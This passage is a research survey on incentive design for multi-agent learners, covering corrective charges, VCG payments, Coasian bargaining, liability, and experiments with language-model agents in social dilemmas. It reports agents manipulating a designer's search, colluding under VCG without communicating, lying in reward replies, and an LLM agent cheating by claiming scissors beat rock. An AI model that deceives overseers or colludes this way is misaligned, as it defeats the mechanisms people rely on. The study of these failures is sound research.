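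| Liu and Dayanıklı | The disease model and everyone's costs | Any observation of how people respond |

An engineer who trains all the agents in a simulation can easily get most of this information. A platform that hosts other companies' agents can usually see their actions but not their rewards or policy parameters, so it would struggle to use the methods of Hua or Yang and colleagues without estimating what it can't see.

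### When agents anticipate the designer

All the adaptive methods assume that agents respond to current incentives without trying to influence future ones. Maheshwari, Kulkarni and colleagues explain in *Inducing Social Optimality in Games via Adaptive Incentive Design* (2022), an earlier version of their work, that agents can treat the charge as fixed if it changes slowly. A patient agent may still notice that its own behavior determines how the charge changes.

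Suppose a firm earns $10q - q^2/2$ from making $q$ units and does $q^2/2$ of harm, so that the marginal harm is $q$. The optimum is 5 units, with a charge of 5 per unit. A firm that takes the charge as given will end up there under the externality rule. But a patient firm that understands the rule knows that if it keeps making $q$ units, the charge will eventually settle at $q$ per unit. Its long-run profit is therefore

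$$10q - \frac{q^2}{2} - q \cdot q,$$

which is highest at 3.33 units:

| Firm's behavior | Output | Profit after charge | Profit before charge minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No charge | 10 | 50 | 0 |
| Takes the charge as given | 5 | 12.5 | 25 |
| Anticipates the rule | 3.33 | 16.7 | 22.2 |

The firm produces too little in order to keep its charge low. The charge still equals the marginal harm, but the firm's output is no longer its best response to that charge, so the proof that a fixed point is optimal doesn't apply. Slowing the designer's updates deters only an impatient firm, because the firm would have to give up profit now for a lower charge later.

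Not every agent can manipulate the charge this way. A single driver among thousands can't noticeably change a toll, and a single person in a mean-field game can't change the regulator's policy. If each unit does the same harm, as in the original polluting-firm example, the charge per unit doesn't depend on output, so the firm can't lower it by producing less.

The binary search is easier to exploit. Suppose the firm whose true price is 8 rejects the designer's opening offer of 10. The designer concludes that the price is between 10 and 20 and offers 15, then 12.5, 11.25 and 10.625, all of which the firm accepts. The firm then receives 10.625 per round instead of the 8.125 it would have received by answering truthfully. It gave up 2 per round while the offer of 10 lasted, but more than recovered this under the offer of 15. The overpayment is only a transfer, but if the firm demanded more than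 16, the harm that its cut in output prevents, the designer would stop buying the cut and the full social loss would return.

The theorem in *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* rules out this strategy by assuming a limit on the firm's regret. A firm that rejects a good offer for a whole round of the search exceeds that limit, even though it earns more overall, because the regret calculation leaves out the better offers that the rejection brings. The paper cites 2025 work by Wu and colleagues on agents that mislead a designer in this way.

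When the firm anticipates the externality rule, the designer can remove its incentive to hold back by billing it for the whole harm, $q^2/2$, instead of charging the marginal rate on every unit. The firm's profit after paying is then $10q - q^2$, which is highest at the optimal 5 units even if the firm knows how the designer sets the bill. But the designer must know the harm at every level of output the firm might choose, not only at the current one.

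## Reports, bargains and liability: when only the agents know the harm

Often a designer can't calculate how much harm any given level of activity causes. The agents that suffer the harm are more likely to know how bad it is, but simply asking them doesn't work. If reporting more harm raises someone else's charge and costs the reporter nothing, every injured agent has a reason to exaggerate.

### Charging agents for their effect on the decision

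The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism removes this reason by making each agent pay for its own influence on the decision. Ng, Yang-Zhao and Cadogan-Cowper (2025), in *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning*, use it to control the harm that learning agents do to one another. Each agent reports how much it values every option, the designer picks the option $a^*$ with the highest total, and agent $i$ pays

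$$p_i = \max_b S_i(b) - S_i(a^*).$$

Here $S_i(b)$ is the total value that all agents except $i$ report for option $b$. The first term is the most the other agents could have had without agent $i$, and the second is what they get with it. The payment is therefore the loss that agent $i$'s presence causes the others.

Suppose A wants to run a heavy job on a server that it shares with B and C. The job slows down everything else on the server, and the agents value the options as follows:

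| | Full speed | Half speed | Off |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 10 | 13 | 8 |

The designer picks half speed. Without A, the job would be off and B and C would have 8 between them. They now have 6, so A pays 2, which is the harm its job does to them. Without B, the job would run at full speed and A and C would have 10 between them instead of 9, so B pays 1. Without C, the designer would still pick half speed, so C pays nothing.

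After paying, A keeps its own value for the chosen option, plus the values B and C report for that option, minus 8. A's report can't change the 8, so A does best if the designer picks the option with the highest sum of A's true value and the others' reports. The designer does this when A tells the truth, so honesty is best for A. If A claimed that full speed was worth 15, it would get full speed but pay 8, leaving it with 2 instead of 5. If B claimed that "off" was worth 11, it would pay 7 for something worth 5 to it.

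This argument covers only one agent lying at a time. If B and C each claim that "off" is worth 12, the designer turns the job off. Neither pays anything, because the other's claim alone would have led to the same decision. Both are better off than before, but the true total falls from 13 to 8.

Learning agents can find such schemes without communicating. Ng and colleagues simulated a VCG auction in which two agents bid for five batches of pollution permits. Both agents learned to bid zero for the first batch, so chance decided who won it. The winner then bid zero again so that the other agent could win the second. They coordinated only by observing how many permits each held.

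The argument for honesty also assumes that agents are self-interested. In another version of the auction, an agent's reward was its own profit minus its rival's. One agent bid 1.9 million for a batch on which it lost 0.9 million, because a lower bid would have let its rival make a profit of about 4.3 million.

### What should a learning agent report?

VCG requires each agent to know what every option is worth to it. Learning agents that report their Q-values as these valuations can waste resources even if every agent is truthful, as Example 5 in Ng and colleagues shows.

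A factory can make one unit of a perishable product in each of two rounds. Agents 1, 2 and 3 value a unit at 100, 80 and 60, and none needs more than one. Agents 1 and 2 are present from the first round, and agent 3 arrives in the second. The highest possible total value is 180, which the group gets if agents 1 and 2 receive one unit each, in either order.

When computing its Q-value, each agent assumes that the designer will do whatever suits that agent best in the next round. Agent 1 therefore puts its value at 100 no matter who gets the first unit, because it expects to get the second if it misses the first. Agents 2 and 3 make the same assumption and report 80 and 60 for every option, so all three agents are counting on the same second unit.

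The designer sees a three-way tie at 240. If it chooses at random, it has a one-in-three chance of giving the first unit to agent 3, who isn't there to use it. Agent 1 then gets the second unit, and the total is 100 instead of 180.

An agent can also gain by lying in these reports. If agent 2 reports a value of 81 for getting the first unit and zero for agent 3 getting it, agent 2 wins the unit and pays nothing. It gains 80, compared with an average of 33 if it is truthful. The usual argument for honesty fails because the Q-values are not the options' true values to the agents.

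Ng and colleagues propose that an agent should instead report what it expects to earn given how the designer will decide later, minus the payments it expects to make later. In the factory example, the reports for the first round become:

| First unit goes to | Agent 1 reports | Agent 2 reports | Agent 3 reports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 100 | 20 | 0 | 120 |
| Agent 2 | 40 | 80 | 0 | 120 |
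| Agent 3 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

If agent 2 gets the first unit, for example, agent 1 wins the second but pays 60 because agent 3 also wants it, which leaves agent 1 with 40. The designer now never gives the first unit to agent 3, and the total is always 180.

To work out these numbers, however, an agent has to know how the environment behaves and what the other agents will report in later rounds. Ng and colleagues call these assumptions extreme and suggest that agents learn approximate models of both. The guarantee is also weaker than for a single decision, since honesty is an agent's best choice only if the other agents are honest too.

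The wrong agent can win if some agents learn to allow for payments before others do. In another example from the same survey, two agents want a treasure at the end of a tunnel that has room for only one. It is worth 100 to the first agent and 90 to the second. If both report these values, the first agent wins and pays 90. But if the first agent subtracts its expected payment and reports 10, while the second still reports 90, the second agent wins even though it values the treasure less. If both subtract their expected payments, they report 10 and 0, and the first agent wins again.

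Ng and colleagues also describe a collusion-resistant mechanism in which the agents' payments to one another add up to zero. But the designer must know or estimate every agent's Q-values, the kind of private information the reports were supposed to supply.

### Letting the two firms bargain

When the polluting firm cuts its output from 10 units to 6, it loses 8 and its downstream neighbor gains 16. If both firms know their own figures, they don't need a designer to choose the output. Any payment between 8 and 16 from the downstream firm to the polluting firm would leave both better off.

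A VCG mechanism could arrange the same deal, but the designer would have to subsidize it. In the version that Ng and colleagues give for a buyer and a seller who start with no obligation to trade, the downstream firm would pay 8, the upstream firm would receive 16, and the designer would supply the other 8.

Coase argued that private bargaining can correct an externality whoever has the legal right to decide. Suppose the downstream firm has the right to clean conditions. The upstream firm would pay between 24 and 42 for permission to make 6 units, because those units earn it 42 and cause 24 of harm. It wouldn't buy permission to make 4 more, which would earn it only 8 and cause 16 of harm. Output is 6 whichever firm has the right, but the upstream firm is much poorer if it has to buy permission.

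This result, which economists call the Coase theorem, depends on clear rights, low bargaining costs, and good information about what is at stake. Scheid and colleagues cite a 2012 study in which Jens Abildtrup and colleagues examined Danish waterworks that could pay farmers to pollute less. Abildtrup and colleagues attribute the theorem's failure there to the breakdown of its assumptions.

Scheid and colleagues relax the condition about information. In their model, neither firm initially knows its own profits, but the downstream firm can offer a payment for a particular level of output. The least it can offer is the profit the upstream firm would give up. These are the costs to the downstream firm once it has learned the right payments:

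| Upstream output | Smallest payment | Harm | Cost to downstream firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| 8 | 2 | 32 | 34 |
| 6 | 8 | 24 | 32 |
| 4 | 18 | 16 | 34 |
| 2 | 32 | 8 | 40 |

The downstream firm chooses 6 units, the social optimum, out of self-interest. The upstream firm ends up with the 50 it could have earned alone, however many units the downstream firm pays for. The downstream firm gets the rest of the total, so it does best when the total is largest.

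The downstream firm finds the payments with the same kind of binary search that the designer uses in *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning*. It then adds a small margin to each estimate and learns which action to pay for and which to take itself.

The upstream firm can use any learning algorithm whose regret stays small, with high probability, in every stretch of rounds with constant offers. Low regret over the whole run isn't enough, because a firm that responds slowly during the search would make its price look higher than it is. The downstream firm also needs an upper limit on how slowly the upstream firm learns. It has to see the upstream firm's actions too, so that it pays only when that firm takes the recommended one.

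Learning by this method can be slow. If the upstream firm uses the standard UCB (upper confidence bound) algorithm, the guaranteed limit on the total welfare loss grows roughly as $T^{3/4}$ over $T$ rounds, so halving the limit on the average loss takes about 16 times as many rounds. With the settings that Scheid and colleagues use for this guarantee, a full search over ten actions in a run planned for 5 million rounds would need about 6.3 million. Their simulation had ten actions and 5 million rounds and still approached the optimum, so it presumably used a shorter search. The externality in the simulation was also a benefit to the neighbor rather than a harm, since the upstream firm would make 5 units alone but 8 at the optimum.

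### Payments among many learners

With more than two agents, payments can pass along a chain. In *Online Decision-Making in Tree-Like Multi-Agent Games with Transfers*, Scheid, Boursier and colleagues (2025) arrange the agents in a tree, where each agent's actions affect its own reward and that of the agent directly above it. Each agent can pay only the agents directly below it.

Suppose a platform would gain 10 if its contractor cleaned up some data. Cleaning would cost the contractor 6, or only 1 if a subcontractor helped, and helping would cost the subcontractor 3. The contractor's price is therefore 1 + 3 = 4. The platform pays the contractor 4 without needing to know that the subcontractor exists. The contractor pays the subcontractor 3, and the group gains 6.

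The paper proves that if every agent knows the right payments and offers them, their separate choices produce the best total. To learn the payments, each agent must wait until those below it have learned to respond well. The proof also assumes nobody manipulates the process. A tree does not cover many common externalities, such as junk traffic in a network where every server sends it to every other.

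Peer incentive methods let agents reward or penalize one another without a tree. An influential early example is LIO, from *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (2020). Each LIO agent learns a function that rewards other agents based on their actions. It adjusts this function by estimating how a reward will change the recipients' behavior and how that change will affect its own original reward. The basic version assumes that agents know one another's policy parameters and update rules, but agents can instead learn models of the others.

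How large a reward must be to support cooperation depends on the size of the game's other rewards. Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026) show this in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* using MATE, a method in which agents exchange tokens of fixed value. In their prisoner's dilemma, a token must be worth at least 1 to support cooperation. If all the game's rewards become ten times as large, the token must be worth at least 10, even though the agents face the same dilemma.

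Their own method, DRIVE, adjusts automatically. If an agent does at least as well as it expected, it sends its latest reward to its neighbor. The neighbor replies with its own average reward minus that number. DRIVE adds the reply to the first agent's reward and subtracts it from the neighbor's. If one agent keeps defecting against a cooperator, the two end up with each other's rewards:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
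|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, original game | −1 | −3 |
| Defect, original game | 0 | −2 |
| Cooperate, with DRIVE | −1 | 0 |
| Defect, with DRIVE | −3 | −2 |

Cooperating is now better whatever the partner does, and this stays true if all the rewards are multiplied by the same positive number.

Altmann and colleagues tested the methods on this game and on larger ones. In Coin, one of the larger games, an agent gains 1 by taking another agent's coin, which costs the owner 2. With stable rewards, DRIVE and MATE did about equally well on the larger games. The researchers then changed the rewards during training, in one case gradually raising them fivefold and in another shrinking them to about 2% of their original size. DRIVE kept the agents cooperating, apart from brief dips when one of the changes took rewards close to zero. MATE got worse in nearly every case, and LIO held up only in the four-agent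 version of Coin.

But DRIVE's payments don't match the harm done. In the table, a lone defector harms its partner by 2 and loses 3, the full difference between their rewards. This causes no problem in a prisoner's dilemma, where the agents should always cooperate. However, if the polluting firm received its neighbor's profit instead of its own, it would stop producing, even though its first six units earn more than the harm they cause.

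DRIVE also relies on honest replies. Altmann and colleagues acknowledge that false replies could impose unjustified penalties and undermine cooperation. Under their formula, an agent raises its own shaped reward by understating its average reward, which gives it the incentive to lie that VCG payments remove. An engineer who writes all the agents' code can prevent such lying, but a platform that hosts other companies' agents may not be able to.

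### Liability and the problem of tracing harm

Courts can make an agent pay for harm after it happens. The designer then doesn't have to predict the harm, but someone has to show who caused it. Kunreuther and Heal doubt that this would work for airlines, because it may be hard to trace a bomb to the airline that accepted the bag. They argue that the cost of settling disputes over the cause favors leaving each airline to bear its own losses unless another was clearly negligent.

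They also knew of no case in which a court had held someone liable for damage to others for failing to invest in protection. Even clear negligence may not be enough to create liability. They cite a New York ruling that a person who negligently sets fire to a building is liable to its owner, but not to the owners of other buildings to which the fire spreads.

In their two-airline example, though, liability wouldn't have to work every time. Suppose an airline recovers a share $s$ of its expected losses from the other airline's bags. If neither airline screens, the compensation they owe each other cancels out, and each still has an expected cost of 280. If A starts to screen at a cost of $c$, it no longer owes anything but can still claim for its expected loss of 200. Screening is therefore cheaper for A if

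$$c + 200(1-s) < 280.$$

| Cost of screening | Share of losses A must be able to recover |
|---|---|
| 95 | More than 7.5% |
| 150 | More than 35% |
| 250 | More than 85% |

Tracing is also easier for an airline that screens. If A's screening is perfect, as the model assumes, any bomb on its plane must have arrived in a transferred bag. With only two airlines, that bag must have come from B. With ten, A would still have to work out which of the other nine was responsible.

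Software can keep better records than a baggage hall. In the computing budget that Paliskara and colleagues studied, cancelling another user's job left a log entry that could have started a claim. Someone would still have had to estimate what the lost job was worth.

Ordinary insurance also fails to correct the externality, partly because losses are hard to trace. Kunreuther and Heal give this as one reason that insurers cover their own customers' losses regardless of who caused them. If B doesn't screen, A's screening therefore saves A's insurer only 80, the reduction in A's own claims. The insurer has no reason to offer a larger discount, and 80 doesn't cover the 95 that screening costs A.

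A single insurer that covers both airlines would also save on B's claims when A screens. B's expected loss falls from 280 to 100, so the insurer saves 180 on B's claims and 80 on A's, a total of 260, and would gain from offering A a discount of 95 or a little more. Kunreuther and Heal say that a monopoly insurer or a social insurance program would have this incentive. The insurer pays for the loss whichever airline caused it, so it only has to check which airlines screen and estimate how much screening reduces total claims, without tracing individual bombs.

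## Do charges and penalties work on language-model agents?

A designer can build a charge into the reward used to train a language model, or describe the charge in the model's instructions without retraining it. The theory of corrective charges covers the first case, but it extends to the second only if the model acts on the payoffs described there.

Suppose language models run the two servers from earlier, and the designer charges 3 for dropping a filter. If the designer applies the charge during training, each dropped filter lowers the model's reward by 3, so the training algorithm makes that choice less likely, even if nobody tells the model about the charge. If the charge appears only in the instructions, the model has to work out that keeping the filter lowers its payoff by 2 and dropping it now lowers its payoff by 3, and then prefer the smaller loss. The charge might make no difference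 to a model that keeps the filter because its instructions call it a responsible administrator, or to one that drops it because it misreads the rules.

When a charge fails, either the agents didn't respond to it or it was the wrong charge. Most of the studies below weren't designed to separate these explanations, but their numbers often help to do so.

### Training models on their own reward

Language models learn from human writing and from training that rewards helpful answers, so they might cooperate more readily than a Q-learner with no prior training. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, tested whether this cooperation survives further training. They trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families in pairs by ordinary reinforcement learning, rewarding each agent only for its own payoff. The models learned greedy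 strategies in all three games tested. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, they first earned more than agents that always defect, but their payoff gradually fell to the same level.

Another game, Trust-and-Split, shows the externality clearly. Two agents divide ten coins in each round. Each privately receives rock, paper or scissors. The agent with the winning hand values each coin at 10, and the other values each at 1. They exchange messages, and then each asks for a number of coins. If both ask for all ten, they get five each.

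The best arrangement gives every coin to the agent that values it more, which earns each agent 50 per round on average. But an agent with the losing hand can gain 5 by asking for all the coins, which reduces its partner's earnings by 50. The trained agents told each other the truth about their hands but still asked for all ten coins.

Piche and colleagues also trained agents on the sum of both rewards, which gives them the same incentive as the correct charge. A third group used a method called Advantage Alignment. The average rewards per round were:

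| Training | With an agent trained the same way | Against an own-reward agent | What the own-reward agent earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Sum of both rewards | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

The models responded almost perfectly to the charge in training, but the charge applied only to the agents trained on it. An agent trained on the summed reward gives up coins to a greedy partner because the partner values them more. The pair earns 68.1 in total, compared with 55 for two greedy agents, but the greedy agent gains more than the whole increase, so its partner earns less than if both were greedy. A company that trained its own agents this way would make them easy for other companies' agents to exploit.

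Advantage Alignment deals with exploitation by teaching agents to reciprocate. Ordinary training reinforces an action according to its advantage $A^1_t$, which is how much better the action turned out for the agent than expected. Advantage Alignment replaces this with

$$A^1_t + \beta\gamma\,A^2_t\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{t-k}A^1_k,$$

where $A^2_t$ is the partner's advantage and $\beta$ sets the weight of the new term. The sum measures how well things have gone for the agent recently. If they have gone well, training reinforces actions that help the partner. If they have gone badly, it reinforces actions that hurt the partner.

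Advantage Alignment makes greed less rewarding through retaliation, as reputation does in a repeated game, rather than through a corrective charge. Piche and colleagues trained a new agent on its own reward against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent, and it learned to cooperate. Against a fixed copy of GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model running with little reasoning, the new agent learned to cheat, sometimes by claiming that scissors beat rock.

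The method is not yet reliable. Two of the eight training runs ended in greedy play, and the successes all come from one model family, Qwen-2.5. When Piche and colleagues tried the same settings on another model, Olmo 3, all three runs broke down into malformed output. Training also requires access to the partner's rewards, which a company would rarely have for a competitor's agent.

### Do models act on the payoffs they read?

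Manoranjan and Gaikwad (2026), in *When Identity Overrides Incentives*, tested the other kind of charge, in which the payoffs appear only in the prompt. Four agents played an industrialist, a government, an activist and a citizen in an environmental policy game. Each chose once between two actions, such as polluting or producing cleanly. In some runs, each agent received a persona, a short description of its role's identity and motives. In some runs, the agents also saw a table of everyone's payoffs for all 16 possible outcomes, while in others they had to infer the incentives from a story.

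Manoranjan and Gaikwad ran 53 four-agent scenarios five times each under each condition, with four fairly small open models. In 41 scenarios, it was a Nash equilibrium for all four agents to choose the environmentally friendly action (the green outcome). In the other 12, the equilibrium was for all four to choose the opposite (the "tragedy" outcome).

With personas, the agents almost never reached the tragedy equilibrium, even when the payoff table was in front of them. Removing the personas and showing the payoffs changed this for the two Qwen models only. These are the shares of runs without personas that ended in an equilibrium:

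| Model | Tragedy scenarios, payoffs shown | Green scenarios, payoffs hidden | Green scenarios, payoffs shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65% | 95.6% | 52.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 90% | 96.1% | 16.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0% | 97.6% | 93.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 0% | 98.0% | 50.2% |

The last column casts doubt on whether even the Qwen models followed their payoffs. Showing Qwen2.5-32B the numbers led it to the equilibrium when that meant polluting, but mostly prevented it from reaching the equilibrium when that was green. The measure is strict, since one wrong choice among four can prevent the equilibrium outcome. If only the green outcome counted and the agents erred independently, 16.6% would mean that each chose correctly about 64% of the time, which is still not much better than the 50% expected from a coin toss.

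The payoffs were correct by construction here, so the failure came from the agents. They may have failed partly because they had trouble reading a table of 64 numbers, which larger models would handle better.

One of the green scenarios includes a carbon tax of $200 per ton, which wipes out the profits from polluting. If agents with personas reach a green outcome in this scenario, the tax may not be the cause, because agents with personas also resisted the tragedy outcome where it was the equilibrium. To measure the tax's effect, a designer would have to run the same story with the same personas and remove only the tax.

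The choice of persona also affects outcomes. Manoranjan and Gaikwad tried seven versions of the personas with the same payoffs, and scenarios produced an average of more than two different outcomes across the versions.

### Penalties that agents impose on each other

In a public goods game, each agent decides how much of its money to put into a shared pot that benefits everyone. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, ran a version with groups of four agents, all copies of one Qwen 2.5 model. Each agent received 20 tokens per round for ten rounds, and every token in the pot paid 0.4 tokens to each agent. An agent that withholds a token gains 0.6 and costs the other three a total of 1.2. A charge of 1.2 per withheld token would match the harm, but any charge above 0.6 would be enough to make a self-interested agent contribute everything.

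No designer sets the charge in Teo's punishment condition. After seeing the contributions, each agent can spend tokens on punishing the others, and every token it spends removes 3 from its target. In the human experiments that Teo uses for comparison, this option raises the average contribution in the final round from 3.0 tokens to 15.2. The models' contributions fell slightly instead:

| Model size (billions of parameters) | Final contribution, no punishment | Final contribution, with punishment | Extra punishment received per token contributed |
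|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.78 | 9.53 | 0.07 |
| 1.5 | 12.99 | 10.79 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 11.45 | 9.12 | −0.01 |
| 7 | 15.56 | 13.59 | 0.54 |
| 14 | 12.47 | 10.29 | 0.41 |
| 32 | 8.01 | 7.50 | −0.25 |

The last column suggests that the charge was wrong at most model sizes. At 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, agents that contributed more were punished more. A self-interested agent should respond by contributing less, and these agents did. At 3 billion, punishment was almost unrelated to contributions, so it gave agents no reason to contribute.

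The largest model did punish low contributors. If the last column counts punishment points, each worth 3 tokens, then withholding a token gained an agent 0.6 tokens but cost it about 0.75 in extra punishment. Contributing was therefore slightly better, yet contributions still fell, so the agents seem not to have responded to the penalties here. This inference is fragile because the pattern of punishment changed considerably when Teo renamed the points "fees" or "deductions". The program that read the agents' answers also recorded a zero whenever it couldn't find a number, so the true amount of punishment may have been higher.

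The difference between the models and people is also smaller than it looks. Without punishment, the models were already contributing at least 8 of their 20 tokens in the final round, so none of them could have raised their contributions by about 12 tokens, as people did.

In an earlier study, *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), agents could avoid penalties altogether. Seven agents played for 15 rounds. At the start of each round, every agent joined either a group whose members could reward and punish one another or a group where nobody could. Each group's contributions were multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally among its members. The table shows six of the nine model settings. The first two in the table are models without a separate reasoning stage. A free-rider here is an agent that contributes 5 or fewer of its 20 tokens.

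| Model | Joined the group with penalties | Free-riders | Average contribution | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.6% | 0% | 18.7 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o | 97.5% | 0% | 13.7 | 48.1 |
| o1-mini | 28.0% | 69.3% | 5.4 | 39.8 |
| o1-preview | 47.6% | 51.4% | 9.2 | 43.5 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 100% | 0% | 11.1 | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 70.5% | 29.5% | 12.6 | 37.0 |

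Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, summarizes the finding by saying that reasoning-focused models opt out of costly peer punishment and free-ride more. This is true of the o1 models, but o3-mini at medium reasoning always joined the group with penalties and never free-rode. The figures for o1-preview and o3-mini at high reasoning each come from a single run.

An agent that joins the group without penalties and contributes nothing has responded correctly to the absence of a charge. If all seven agents are in that group, an agent gains 0.77 for each token it withholds. One reason o1-mini gave was that the group had no mechanism to enforce cooperation and contributing nothing would maximize its own payoff. The problem was that the charge was optional. Charging every agent would remove the choice, though the experiment doesn't show how o1-mini would have behaved then.

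The cooperative models are not good evidence that penalties work either. Among GPT-4o agents, the ratio of punishments to rewards rounds to zero. These agents may have cooperated because of the rewards or because punishment was possible, or they may have cooperated without either.

Punishment by peers is also more wasteful than a tax. The designer can return the money from a tax, but each punishment here destroys 4 tokens, 1 from the punisher and 3 from the target. With no contributions and no sanctions, every agent would earn 40. The contributions of the o3-mini agents at high reasoning should have raised this to about 47.5, but they lost more than that gain by punishing one another and ended up with 37.0.

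These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and later results are mixed. In Borah's shared-resource setup, when all agents had equal power, the reasoning model o3 kept the resource going for the full 12 rounds in all five runs. Another reasoning model, o4-mini, did so in two of five.

### A tax on irrigation

The clearest success for a tax comes from a simulation in which language models didn't choose how the households responded to it. *LLM-augmented empirical game theoretic simulation for social-ecological systems* (Shi, Frantz and colleagues, 2025) models nine households along the Amu Darya, a river in Central Asia, over 100 years. Each household decides how many fields to irrigate. Upstream households take their water first, which leaves less for the farms downstream and for the fish in the lake at the river's end.

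In the version with a tax, each household plays a game with its neighbor. If the upstream household plans $s_u$ fields and the downstream one plans $s_d$, the upstream household pays

$$\tau\,(s_u + s_d)\,s_u,$$

where $\tau$ is the strength of the tax. With plans for 4 and 2 fields, for example, it pays 6 at $\tau = 0.25$ and 24 at $\tau = 1$. The downstream household pays the same total rate on its own fields. After 100 years, the results were:

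| Tax strength | Budget of poorest household | Budget of richest household | Share of activity combining farming and fishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −246 | 3,310 | 6.3% |
| 0.25 | 4,042 | 4,620 | 100% |
| 1 | 3,950 | 4,550 | 100% |

Without the tax, the first three households took so much water that the others fell into debt within about ten years. With the tax, even the poorest household ended up richer than the richest household did without it.

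A language model only read a description of the river and identified the games being played. A human expert then rewrote the payoffs, and a conventional program computed the Nash equilibrium. The result therefore shows what households would do if they followed their payoffs, but not whether language models would do so.

It also doesn't show that the charge was right. Shi and colleagues call it a Pigouvian tax, but they base it on the number of planned fields, not on an estimate of lost crops or fish. They tested only two positive values for the tax, and the weaker one did slightly better.

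In other versions of the simulation, language models did choose the number of fields, and Shi and colleagues tried to change their behavior by prompting them to be self-interested, balanced or altruistic. The poorest household ended in debt in all 18 combinations of model, prompt and type of simulation. The altruistic prompt didn't reliably help. With gpt-oss-20b in one version, the poorest household finished at −3,122 under the altruistic prompt and −895 under the self-interested one.

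Shi and colleagues conclude that changing the payoffs works better than prompting for altruism. But a solver that finds equilibria made the choices in one of the versions they compared, and a language model made them in the others, so the payoffs and prompts weren't the only difference. It would be fairer to tell the language-model farmers about the tax and test how they respond.

### Laws that agents write for themselves

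In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let agents design their own remedies. Five agents fish a shared lake for up to 12 rounds, and each needs 7 fish per round to avoid starving. The fish left in the lake double by the next round, up to the lake's capacity. Agents can propose laws, written as short computer programs, that limit catches, fine or expel agents, or move money between them. If a majority votes for a law, its program runs automatically every round.

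Rehm ran eight models five times each in every condition, and counted how often the group lasted all 12 rounds without anyone starving:

| Fishery | Sustainable catch (five agents need 35) | Without laws | With laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abundant | 50 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Declining | Falls to 32.5 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Fatally scarce | Falls to 28 | 0% | 2.5% |

Under abundance, 30 runs succeeded instead of 21. This improvement is statistically significant on its own (p = 0.035) but not after correction for the six comparisons Rehm made (p = 0.211). It is also limited evidence about penalties in particular, because 47% of the agents' proposals were catch limits and 30% were welfare payments.

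Under fatal scarcity, no charge could have solved the problem by itself, because the lake eventually yields 7 fish too few per round and a penalty for overfishing doesn't create more fish. A reserve of 100 units, which could cover that shortfall for all 12 rounds, raised the success rate to 27.5%, nearly always with all five members still present. Turning on extended reasoning also helped the group survive, raising the success rate to the same 27.5%, but in every one of those successes the group had expelled members.

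The votes on expulsion give some evidence of how agents respond to a private cost. In a separate experiment, Rehm showed agents a law that would expel someone in a later round. Naming the person it would expel reduced support by 38.6 percentage points if that person was the voter and by 5.5 points if it was someone else. The agents weighed their private cost when the ballot made it plain, but otherwise they were about as willing to approve their own expulsion as someone else's.

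### The announced rule and the code

A charge can also fail because the program that applies it doesn't match its description. *Incentive Pathologies in a Live LLM Agent Arena* (Lei and Lei, 2026) examined AITRAP, a public platform where 22 agents earn credits by adding steps to chains of reasoning. On October 21, 2026, the platform announced that continuing a chain at a depth of four or more would earn ten times the usual reward.

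Lei and Lei used the code and payment records to work out what the platform actually paid. An agent that qualified received a base reward of 100 and a bonus of 180, for a total of 2.8 times the base. They give the figure as 2.85 because they include 5 credits that the platform recorded but hadn't paid. A bonus of 180 would have given the promised factor of ten if the base reward had been 20. Lei and Lei list nine possible explanations for the gap, including a different version of the code and a different way of counting, but don't choose between them.

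The code also sets four conditions for the bonus, including that the previous step must belong to another agent and that nobody may have continued it before. These two conditions stop agents from collecting bonuses by extending their own work. But if an agent does extend its own step, neither it nor the next agent to continue from the same step gets a bonus. The second agent misses out on 180 credits because of the first, which isn't charged for this, so the rule creates a negative externality of its own. Lei and Lei suggest paying the bonus for the first continuation by a different agent, which would remove the problem. A few steps met all four conditions and still earned no bonus, for reasons Lei and Lei couldn't identify.

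They also compared activity before and after the platform changed its incentives. The four most active agents held 97.2% of the total activity score on October 19 and 49.4% on October 25. These comparisons are observational. In those six days, the platform changed its tax rates, its base rewards and the code that selects some agents' actions, so nobody can tell which change mattered. That code had previously been fixed to prefer one type of action, so part of the earlier behavior wasn't a response to rewards. The paper's first author created the platform.

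A mismatch between announced and actual payments affects trained and instructed agents differently. Reinforcement learning responds to the payments the code makes, regardless of what was announced. A model that only reads the rules will act on the announcement, at least until it sees payments that contradict it. If agents ignore an advertised tenfold bonus, they may be failing to respond to incentives, or they may have noticed that the actual bonus is much smaller. The designer has to check the payment records before deciding which explanation is right.
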